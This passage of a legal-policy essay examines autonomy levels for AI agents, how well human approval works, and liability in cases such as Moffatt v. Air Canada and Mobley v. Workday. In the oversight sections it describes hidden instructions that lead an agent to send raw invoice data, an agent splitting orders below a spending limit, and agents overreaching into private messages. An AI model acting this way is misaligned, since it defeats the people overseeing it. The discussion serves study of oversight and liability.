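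The researchers assigned the grades using their own judgement, and they call for further work on consistent measurement. They propose no new legal duty. The profile is meant to help regulators match safeguards to risk. For example, periodic review may be enough for an agent at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Because new tools can change an agent's profile, the researchers favour regular reassessment of each deployment. At least one regulator, the ICO, already lists all four dimensions among the measures researchers use to evaluate agents.

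### Levels that decide who is liable

A third proposal attaches legal consequences to autonomy levels. *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a case study and offered a preliminary scale to structure discussions of liability. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) developed the proposal into a policy brief for the think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

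The brief's five levels depend on how broad the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools. Courts and insurers would use the levels as a guide, though the brief acknowledges that nobody yet has a sound benchmark to measure them. Users would carry most of the responsibility at the lower levels, and developers (both the model's maker and whoever builds the software around it) would carry more at the higher ones. Strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, might be appropriate at Level 5. The brief is inconsistent about Level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at that level, but in its main discussion it stays with the user.

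The 2024 Act has a single pass-or-fail test, although Soder and colleagues describe British vehicle law as relying on levels of autonomy. This makes the Act a weak precedent for a five-step scale. Their brief recognises that agents have no equivalent of the Act's authorisation system, and concludes that users must therefore take more care in choosing an agent.

It also warns of moral hazard. If less control always meant less liability, people might deploy highly autonomous agents in the belief that someone else would pay for any harm. This problem is worse for software than for cars, because the user often sets the level of autonomy. The hiring company could stop requiring approval for the shortlist, which would move its agent up a level, and then argue that the developer should bear more of the responsibility. Any scheme for agents would need a rule like the British one on users who interfere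 with a car's equipment, so that customers cannot reduce their liability by removing a safeguard.

### Grading the hiring agent

Under the user-role scheme, the hiring agent as a whole is at Level 4 because the manager has to approve the shortlist. Its rejections, taken alone, are at Level 5 because the company can only read about them afterwards.

Under the four-dimension scheme, the agent's autonomy is probably 3, the level for agents that do most tasks alone but need a person for "critical determinations". That assumes the shortlist is the only critical decision. If the 180 rejections were also critical, as those applicants could fairly argue, the grade would be higher. The agent's goal complexity is 3 or 4, and its generality is about 2 because all its tasks belong to recruitment.

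Efficacy is harder to grade because the scale has only three environments: simulated ones, those where the agent can affect the world only through human intermediaries, and physical ones. Software that emails a rejection with no person in between fits none of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a 3 to Claude with tools, which can also act directly in other software, so 3 is the nearest grade.

The schemes differ most clearly on a much simpler agent that sorts incoming applications into folders by job title all day, without asking anyone or sending anything.

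| | Hiring agent | Folder-sorting agent |
|---|---|---|
| User-role level | 4 | 5 |
| Autonomy, on the four-dimension scheme | 3 | 1 |
| Efficacy, on the four-dimension scheme | 3 | 2 or lower |

The folder-sorter ranks as more autonomous than the hiring agent on the user-role scheme, which measures how little the user has to do, because it needs nothing from the user. It ranks as much less autonomous on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, which takes into account how many tasks a system can do alone, because it does only one. Both rankings are reasonable, but a statute that imposed duties on "agents at Level 4 or above" would cover both programs or neither, depending on which scheme its drafters had copied.

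### Whether to write levels into law

The best argument for writing autonomy levels into law is the incentive they would give developers. Soder and colleagues expect that if the law held Level 5 agents to a higher standard, developers would build more agents that require approval for payments and other risky actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that rules without gradations risk applying the same standards to very different agents, which burdens harmless agents and leaves gaps in the regulation of dangerous ones. Levels could also help companies whose agents deal with each other. A job site cannot see how a hiring company has configured its agent, but it could check a certificate stating the agent's level.

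The arguments against are stronger, at least for now. Nobody can yet measure the levels reliably, and a single number for a whole agent would hide the difference between the rejections and the shortlist. A change of settings can move an agent up or down a level in a minute, so the label a regulator checks may already be out of date. People would also have a reason to stay just below any threshold. Osmond and Jego warn that defining agentic AI as Levels 4 and 5 would create a safe harbour for agents at Level 3 that already act through tools. A company could also reach a lower level by adding an approval button that someone presses without reading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

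Lawmakers can get most of the benefit by grading tasks instead of agents. Hacker and Holweg's proposed traffic-light system does this, and Article 22 GDPR in effect does too, since it applies to individual decisions. Under such a rule, the company would have to involve a person in each rejection but not in each advert, whatever the agent's overall level.

Levels are better suited to contracts and technical standards. A vendor could promise a hiring company that its agent will never go above the approver level when rejecting applicants, and that the company cannot switch off this limit. The company could enforce the promise if the agent sent rejections on its own, and a court could check the permission settings and the log to see whether the vendor had kept it.

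## Human approval and long chains of steps

A vendor that promises to keep a hiring agent at the approver level assumes that approval has some effect. Several of the legal tests depend on the same assumption, because they no longer cover a system once a person properly reviews what it does. Much of the data on how well people review agents comes from programming, where people first used agents on a large scale.

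### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

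Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

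Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement that an automated check would replace most approval requests for many subscribers. Users had been approving 97 percent of the requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran a test in which it hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

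Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers may have taken less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects. But the decline over a session matches what software practitioners described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) partly attributes 105 of the 290 reports it studied to user review. In 80 of them the user had allowed everything automatically, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything.

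These results fit badly with the legal tests. The American contract statutes count a tired user's approval as review by an individual but do not count approval by an automated check, even though the check may well be the better safeguard against dangerous commands. Human review can serve other purposes, however, such as giving the affected person someone who can listen and answer for the result. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias.

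### Reviewers of job applicants

Programmers mostly look for damage to files and systems. A manager who reviews a hiring agent has to notice unfair treatment, which two large experiments suggest is at least as hard.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI advice, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to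 discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, which is too much readiness to take it. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not correct its bias.

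*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people agreed with the AI much more closely. In the study, 528 people in the United States had four minutes to choose three of five applicants, four of whom had similar qualifications. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Even people who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it.

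The studies' set-ups may explain why their results differ. Wilson and colleagues used an online panel and a strict time limit, and because the applicants were similarly qualified, the AI's advice was an easy way to choose between them. The Joint Research Centre used professionals, who stated their own preferences before seeing the AI's. Neither group reliably removed the AI's bias, although a law that relies on human review would need reviewers to do so.

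### Where review helps

Human reviewers catch some errors, especially when they know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while most of the nine tested people with little stake in the task or little knowledge of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra work or when they already thought well of AI.

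Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones. They blocked far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, probably in part because they had only 18 requests to review, all in plain language.

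Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than the result for approving every action. It still gives a hiring company reason to doubt that an "ask" setting counts as human oversight.

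People's approval decisions also depend on what the request shows them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions. With an ordinary request, people approved 55 percent of the actions that broke the user's instructions. When the screen also showed the exact action, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5 percent. A display that gave the combined effect in one statement lowered this to 24.2 percent, although this last improvement is statistically uncertain. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions, and the typical decision took 33 seconds with the combined display instead of 16. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 200 actions would take nearly two hours.

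### Two hundred tool calls and ten approvals

Suppose the hiring company later fills a smaller post, and the agent makes 200 tool calls. Of these, 160 read documents, search or take notes, 12 change a calendar, 8 order adverts, 15 send rejections and 5 send interview invitations. The manager approves 10 calls: the 5 invitations, 4 of the advert orders and 1 calendar change.

Each legal text implies its own way of counting human involvement. A human was involved in 10 of the 200 steps, or 5 percent. The share is 100 percent if the manager's opening instruction counts as involvement in everything that followed. It is 25 percent (5 of 20) if only messages that affect an applicant count, and zero if only rejections count.

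| Legal text | What counts | Result for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Real human involvement in each decision that seriously affects a person | None of the 15 rejections |
| American contract statutes | Review of each action | 4 of the 8 orders; an electronic agent made the rest |
| UN model law, on attribution | Who uses the system | All 8 orders belong to the company |
| UK self-driving test | Somebody monitoring, ready to intervene at once | Nobody monitored, so the 10 approvals do not help |
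| US weapons directive | An operator's choice of each target or specific group | Autonomous, because it chose 15 people alone |
| Geneva weapons text | What the system is capable of doing alone | Autonomous, however many calls the manager approves |
| EU AI Act, definition | Whether the design needs full manual involvement | An AI system, even with 200 approvals |
| Colorado's AI law | Whether the technology materially influenced the decision | All 20 applicants covered |

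None of these texts uses the 5 percent figure, although it is the easiest measure to calculate from a log. The opening instruction is enough to make the company responsible for the orders, but it does not make the rejections human decisions.

A company can also change the figures without changing the work. If the agent sends all 15 rejections in one bulk call and the manager approves it, the human share by step rises only from 5 to about 6 percent, but the share of rejections with an approval rises from zero to 100 percent. Courts that have refused to accept token review would consider what she examined, while an automatic compliance report would probably record only that she approved the call.

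### When harmless steps add up

Approving steps one at a time fails when the harm comes from their combination. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer remembers how the agent made the file. When a violation depended on a link between several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the combined display and 7 of 30 with the log.

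Per-order spending limits have the same weakness. If the hiring company requires approval for any order above 100 euros, the agent can place 40 orders of 50 euros and spend 2,000 euros without asking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the agent may have found that small orders go through. A limit on the running total would solve the problem.

An agent's steps are harder to add up when they lead to decisions about people. Suppose the agent sorts job applications by distance from the workplace, moves incomplete ones to a separate folder and shows the manager the first 20. Each step is ordinary filing, but together they determine which applicants have no chance of getting the job. For Article 22 to apply, a court would have to treat the chain as one decision. The SCHUFA ruling would allow this, and the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act similarly treat linked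 systems as one.

Reviewing a plan before work starts may help, because a plan shows how the steps are meant to combine. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans they saw, compared with 3 percent of single requests. People may reject a plan because they want the job done differently rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are at least reading it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to a simple yes or no, along with letting people edit a proposed action and flagging irreversible ones. Agents can change their plans during a run, so approval should lapse when a plan changes significantly.

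### When one agent hires another

Delegation splits information among the agents' owners. The hiring agent may tell the other vendor's booking agent to cancel 12 interview slots. An employee of the booking firm sees a calendar change and approves it, without knowing that 12 applicants have been rejected. Because she reviewed the step, it would probably not be the act of an electronic agent under the American contract statutes. But her approval would not be meaningful involvement under the GDPR, because she had neither the information nor the authority to reconsider the applicants.

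The company that supplies the underlying model may know even less. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into one task, so it analyses each tool call in isolation. It may therefore miss a human review that happens later in the customer's own system, or a harmful task whose individual calls look harmless.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this can also happen within a single system. Planning, executing and evaluating components may obscure critical information before anyone sees a result, and one agent may fail to pass on something another needs. A partial remedy is for every delegated request to state the purpose of the whole task and whether the step affects a person. The booking firm could then refuse cancellations that amount to rejections, or send them back to the hiring manager. The firm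 would still depend on the first agent to describe the purpose honestly, so the hiring company's software should add this information where the model cannot change it.

### Whether human oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He finds that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these approaches expects of them. He argues that requiring oversight therefore not only lets errors through but also gives officials a false sense of security about systems they should improve or reject.

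Human approval also shifts blame to the person who approves. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors, who chose the system, more responsible than the officers at the end of the process. The manager in the hiring case is in a similar position to the officers. She did not choose the agent, the deadline or the number of applications on her screen, but the approval is recorded under her name.

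Green's evidence mostly concerns programs that predict or score, and it predates today's agents. It includes at least one evaluation favourable to human oversight, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But in a later experiment, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), adding a person increased the uptake of automated decision-making and reduced its accuracy. This is close to Green's fear that human involvement makes a system more acceptable without making it better.

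Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed human review works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification and evidence. Walter (2023) argues similarly about the AI Act that people should act as monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm.

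Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis and add that supervising agents gradually erodes the skills that supervision needs. They conclude, however, that developers should design agents to pause at important points, and that employers should train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and keep their professional skills in use. Green agrees that better design may help, for instance if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. He doubts that it can solve the problem, because organisations adopt these systems on the grounds that they outperform the people who then have to check them.

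The experiments support a position between the two. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, better displays cut wrong approvals by more than half, which is a strong reason to specify oversight in detail. But people still approved nearly one in four forbidden actions, so a law should not treat a reviewer's presence as proof of protection.

Both sides could accept a rule requiring companies that rely on human review to show that their reviewers catch mistakes. The hiring company could mix ten clearly suitable applicants into the agent's proposed rejections and count how many the manager catches. If she catches two, her authority to change the outcome is mainly nominal. The company should then change what she sees and how many cases she handles, or stop using the agent for rejections.

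## Fault and responsibility when an agent causes harm

A company may test the manager who reviews its agent's rejections and find that she catches only two of every ten wrong ones. If it changes nothing, anyone who sues over a later rejection can use the result to show that the company knew its safeguard did not work. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, liability for an agent's act usually depends on what the people around the software did or failed to do.

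### Careless people and careless software

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a harm that the law compensates. Someone who uses an AI agent can be careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. For example, a company using an agent to hire staff might buy it without testing it on real applications, tell it to fill a post by Friday without naming any grounds for rejection, or ignore complaints about the results.

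A company can be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent would do, because courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy suffered severe burns. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a company that lets an agent delete records can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones, even if the steps that lead to the mistake are bizarre.

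Vicarious liability would be simpler for victims, because it makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. Like command responsibility, it does not extend to software, because a program cannot commit a wrong. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as tools of the people who use them.

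Oddly, the law treats harm caused by staff and harm caused by software differently. If a warehouse worker carelessly sends a forklift into a visitor, the company pays, but if an agent directing the forklifts causes the same accident, the visitor has to trace the harm to a careless person or a defective product.

### A false answer from a chatbot

Courts have found it easier to link harm to the company when the harm comes from a false statement. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page saying they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 for two flights and asked for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

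In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided a negligent misrepresentation claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Such a claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Rivers also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

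Air Canada offered no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers could find a lack of care without deciding what a careful airline would have done. A better-prepared defendant might show that it had tested its chatbot extensively, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Even so, the reasoning would fit a case where a hiring agent wrongly tells an applicant she has the job and she resigns from her old one. Her claim would be weaker if the message included a clear statement that only the manager can make offers, because her reliance has to be reasonable.

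A developer may also avoid liability if the reader recognises that an output is false. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had prompted ChatGPT and recognised within about 90 minutes that its answer was false. In Chang's analysis, the journalist remained the decision-maker. When an agent acts on its own output, nobody has time to catch the error first.

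### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was one.

Judge Rita Lin let that argument proceed in July 2024, though according to the law firm Seyfarth she dismissed a claim that Workday was an employment agency. As Chang recounts, she found that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and so did more than apply employers' criteria by rote. By contrast, she reasoned, the seller of a spreadsheet program only provides a tool, even if an employer uses it to sort workers by birthdate and filter out those over forty. She dismissed the claims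 of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification, regardless of intent.

The agent in this theory is Workday, a company. The argument does not depend on software being a legal agent, although Chang blurs this point by concluding that "the algorithm was always the agent". It does depend on employers having control over Workday, whose decision rules they cannot inspect. Chang answers that agency law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can reconfigure features, audit results, override rejections and end the contract. That is convincing, since a lawyer is a client's agent even though the client cannot follow every judgement the lawyer makes.

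Chang also expects the theory to survive changes in federal policy. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but the Supreme Court tells judges to give undefined terms such as "agent" their common-law meaning, even without such guidance.

Software that only recommends candidates is harder to classify. Under Chang's test, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost always follow its recommendations. As with credit scores after the SCHUFA ruling, the answer depends on how customers use the output, so one vendor could be the agent of some customers and not of others. The test reflects who has the power to decide, but vendors could apply it only if they tracked how often each customer overrides their recommendations.

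The case is still far from a final judgment, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under that law is direct and does not depend on whether its customers are liable. Law360's docket for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a July report that Lin refused an immediate appeal on the age claims.

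### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon objects to AI agents using its store. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on a user's behalf. Before Comet's launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

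In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off a website that had prohibited them. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found continued access may be illegal once a website prohibits it, even with the user's permission. She relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier ruling against a company that had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, and the appeal court suspended her order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

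The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that "whoever" means a person, that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was therefore the one accessing Amazon.

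Perplexity needed no permission because, on these facts, the user had accessed Amazon and Perplexity had not. The court did not decide that a user's permission overrides a website owner's refusal, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate users through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that Perplexity's own liability in tort also remains undecided. Customers therefore face more legal risk than the outcome suggests. If the hiring company sends its agent to a job site that bans agents, the company itself may be in breach of contract.

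The result might differ for an agent that runs on its vendor's servers and contacts websites from there, because the vendor's own computers would then be communicating with the site.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeal court something that was contradicted by Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to.

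### California's AB 316

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Much like the EU AI Act, the statute defines AI as a system that varies in its level of autonomy, so the same rule applies to chatbots and fully independent agents.

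The statute removes one defence and adds no new duty. Claimants must still prove everything they had to prove before, including carelessness in negligence claims. Defendants may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

"The agent did it by itself" and "we could not have foreseen it" can describe the same event, which makes the two defences hard to separate. Suppose the hiring agent starts rejecting people with career gaps, although nobody told it to. The vendor cannot argue that the agent's choice breaks the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does, but it can show that it tested for this behaviour and found none. A sensible rule would let courts consider what the defendant knew and what precautions it took, but give the agent's independence no weight by itself. A court that accepted "agents are unpredictable"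 as proof that a harm was unforeseeable would in effect allow the barred defence.

### Europe and Britain

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for claimants to prove their cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved fault and showed that it had probably influenced the system's output, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the output unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault and causation therefore remain matters for each member state's law.

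The Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, in July 2025. It describes how autonomous systems and long supply chains may make causation or knowledge hard to prove, so that sometimes no person is liable for a harm. The paper raises legal personality for AI as a possible, radical answer but does not propose any reforms.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the philosophical version of this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker or user of an ordinary machine meets this condition. But a machine that learns may act on rules that its maker did not write and its user cannot predict. Neither then has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either. Matthias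 concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

The argument that nobody may be liable for harm an agent causes is strongest where a crime or tort requires a state of mind, such as intent, that no person had. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed early, while his claims about discriminatory effects survived. At the hearing in Amazon's case, according to Stockopedia, a judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

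Matthias's argument is much weaker for negligence, since the law does not require the defendant to have predicted the machine's particular act. Releasing something among other people can be careless precisely because it is unpredictable. Matthias's condition also fits blame better than compensation. An employer can have to pay for an employee's mistake without having controlled or predicted it, and few people find that unjust.

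A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care and the harm was of an unexpected kind, or when several companies contributed and the victim cannot prove whose part caused the harm. The second situation is likely to be more common with agents. Because the problem there is a lack of evidence, better logs would narrow the gap more than a new theory of responsibility would.

### Proposed remedies

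Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that because programs have no intentions, the law should judge their conduct by objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people and organisations that use them to those standards. In their view, nobody should owe less care because software has replaced a person. In the warehouse example, the company would be liable if the agent moved the forklift in a way that a careful worker would not have.

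It is hard to decide whether courts should compare an agent with humans on the single act that caused harm or on its overall record. An agent may make half as many mistakes as human recruiters, yet reject somebody because of an unusual font, which no human would do. Judging the act comes close to strict liability, while judging the record leaves the victim of such an error without compensation. Judging the act is better, because courts do not excuse a driver's negligence just because the driver is usually careful.

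Strict liability would apply even if the operator had taken reasonable care. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed it for operators of high-risk AI, capped at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage and certain other losses. It suits physical harm well but hiring badly, because every rejection hurts the applicant and nearly all are lawful. A rejected applicant would still need a rule, such as discrimination law, that makes the rejection wrongful.

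*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes preventing the harm by having developers design agents, above all those that work for governments, to refuse illegal actions. It adds that the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. The hiring agent could refuse an order to reject everyone over forty, but it would have more trouble with indirect discrimination, which can't be seen in any single rejection. Because the proposal provides no compensation for victims, it supplements liability but cannot replace it.

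Legal personhood would make the agent itself the defendant. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", while Utah prohibited legal personhood for AI in 2024. Since an agent has no money of its own, the law would have to make its user fund or insure it. The user would still pay, and victims could go uncompensated if the user provided too little funding.

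Of these proposals, Ayres and Balkin's would solve the most problems with the least change to the law, because courts already know how to judge whether an employee acted carelessly.

### Tracing a wrongful rejection

Suppose 100 women and 100 men applied for the night-shift post, and the agent passed 5 women and 15 men to the manager. The agent treated career breaks as a sign of unreliability, and more women than men had taken one. Under American enforcement guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate was 5 percent, one-third of the men's 15 percent, so it fell below that threshold.

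The hiring company is the easiest to hold liable. In the United States it would have to show that avoiding people with career breaks is job-related and necessary for the business. EU law has a similar rule on indirect discrimination, and the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination in hiring does not depend on fault. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here, because liability does not depend on what anyone could foresee or control. An ordinary negligence claim would help the applicants less, since negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses such as a missed job.

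The manager's click on the shortlist would not protect the company from liability, because under the American case law that Chang cites, a discriminatory stage in a selection process is unlawful even if the overall result is balanced. The manager herself would probably owe no damages, as the Ninth Circuit does not hold individual supervisors personally liable under these federal statutes.

The AI agent's vendor could be liable in the United States as the company's legal agent if *Mobley* holds. The case for liability is strong because no person at the company saw the 180 rejections. California's regulations, revised in October 2025, define an agent to include anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf, even through an automated system. The applicants have a weaker claim against the vendor in Europe, because the vendor is a processor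 under the GDPR and generally owes them compensation only if it broke its own duties or departed from the company's lawful instructions.

The model's developer is the furthest from liability. Chang finds no agency relationship between a publisher of open model weights and an employer that runs the model, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. A developer that sells access to its model has a contract with the vendor, but usually has not agreed to select anyone's staff. This fits poorly with a test based on who really decides, since the model may have done nearly all the weighing of candidates. The developer's position would change if it marketed the model for recruitment, or knew that the model penalised career breaks and did not disclose it.

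Applicants would also have to show that the bias came from the model. An expert could run the same 200 applications many times, replacing the model, the vendor's standing instructions and the company's own instruction one at a time. If the gap between women and men disappears only when the model changes, the model is the likely source. If removing "by Friday" from the company's instruction closes the gap, the company is the likely source. The applicants would need access to the software and its logs to run these tests, and the abandoned EU directive would have allowed courts to order that kind of disclosure.

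The party that pays the applicants may not bear the final cost, because software contracts often contain indemnities, which are promises by one side to cover the other's legal losses. Chang notes that Workday negotiates such terms with more than ten thousand customers. A hiring company that accepted the vendor's standard terms without reading them may have agreed to cover the vendor's legal losses.

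## Product liability for agents as software

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care, so an applicant who cannot prove that anyone was careless might hope to sue over the software itself. The EU's 1985 product liability rules were written for physical goods. Their replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly covers software, and a claim under it does not depend on how autonomous the software is. It would still do little for the applicant, because it compensates only certain kinds of damage.

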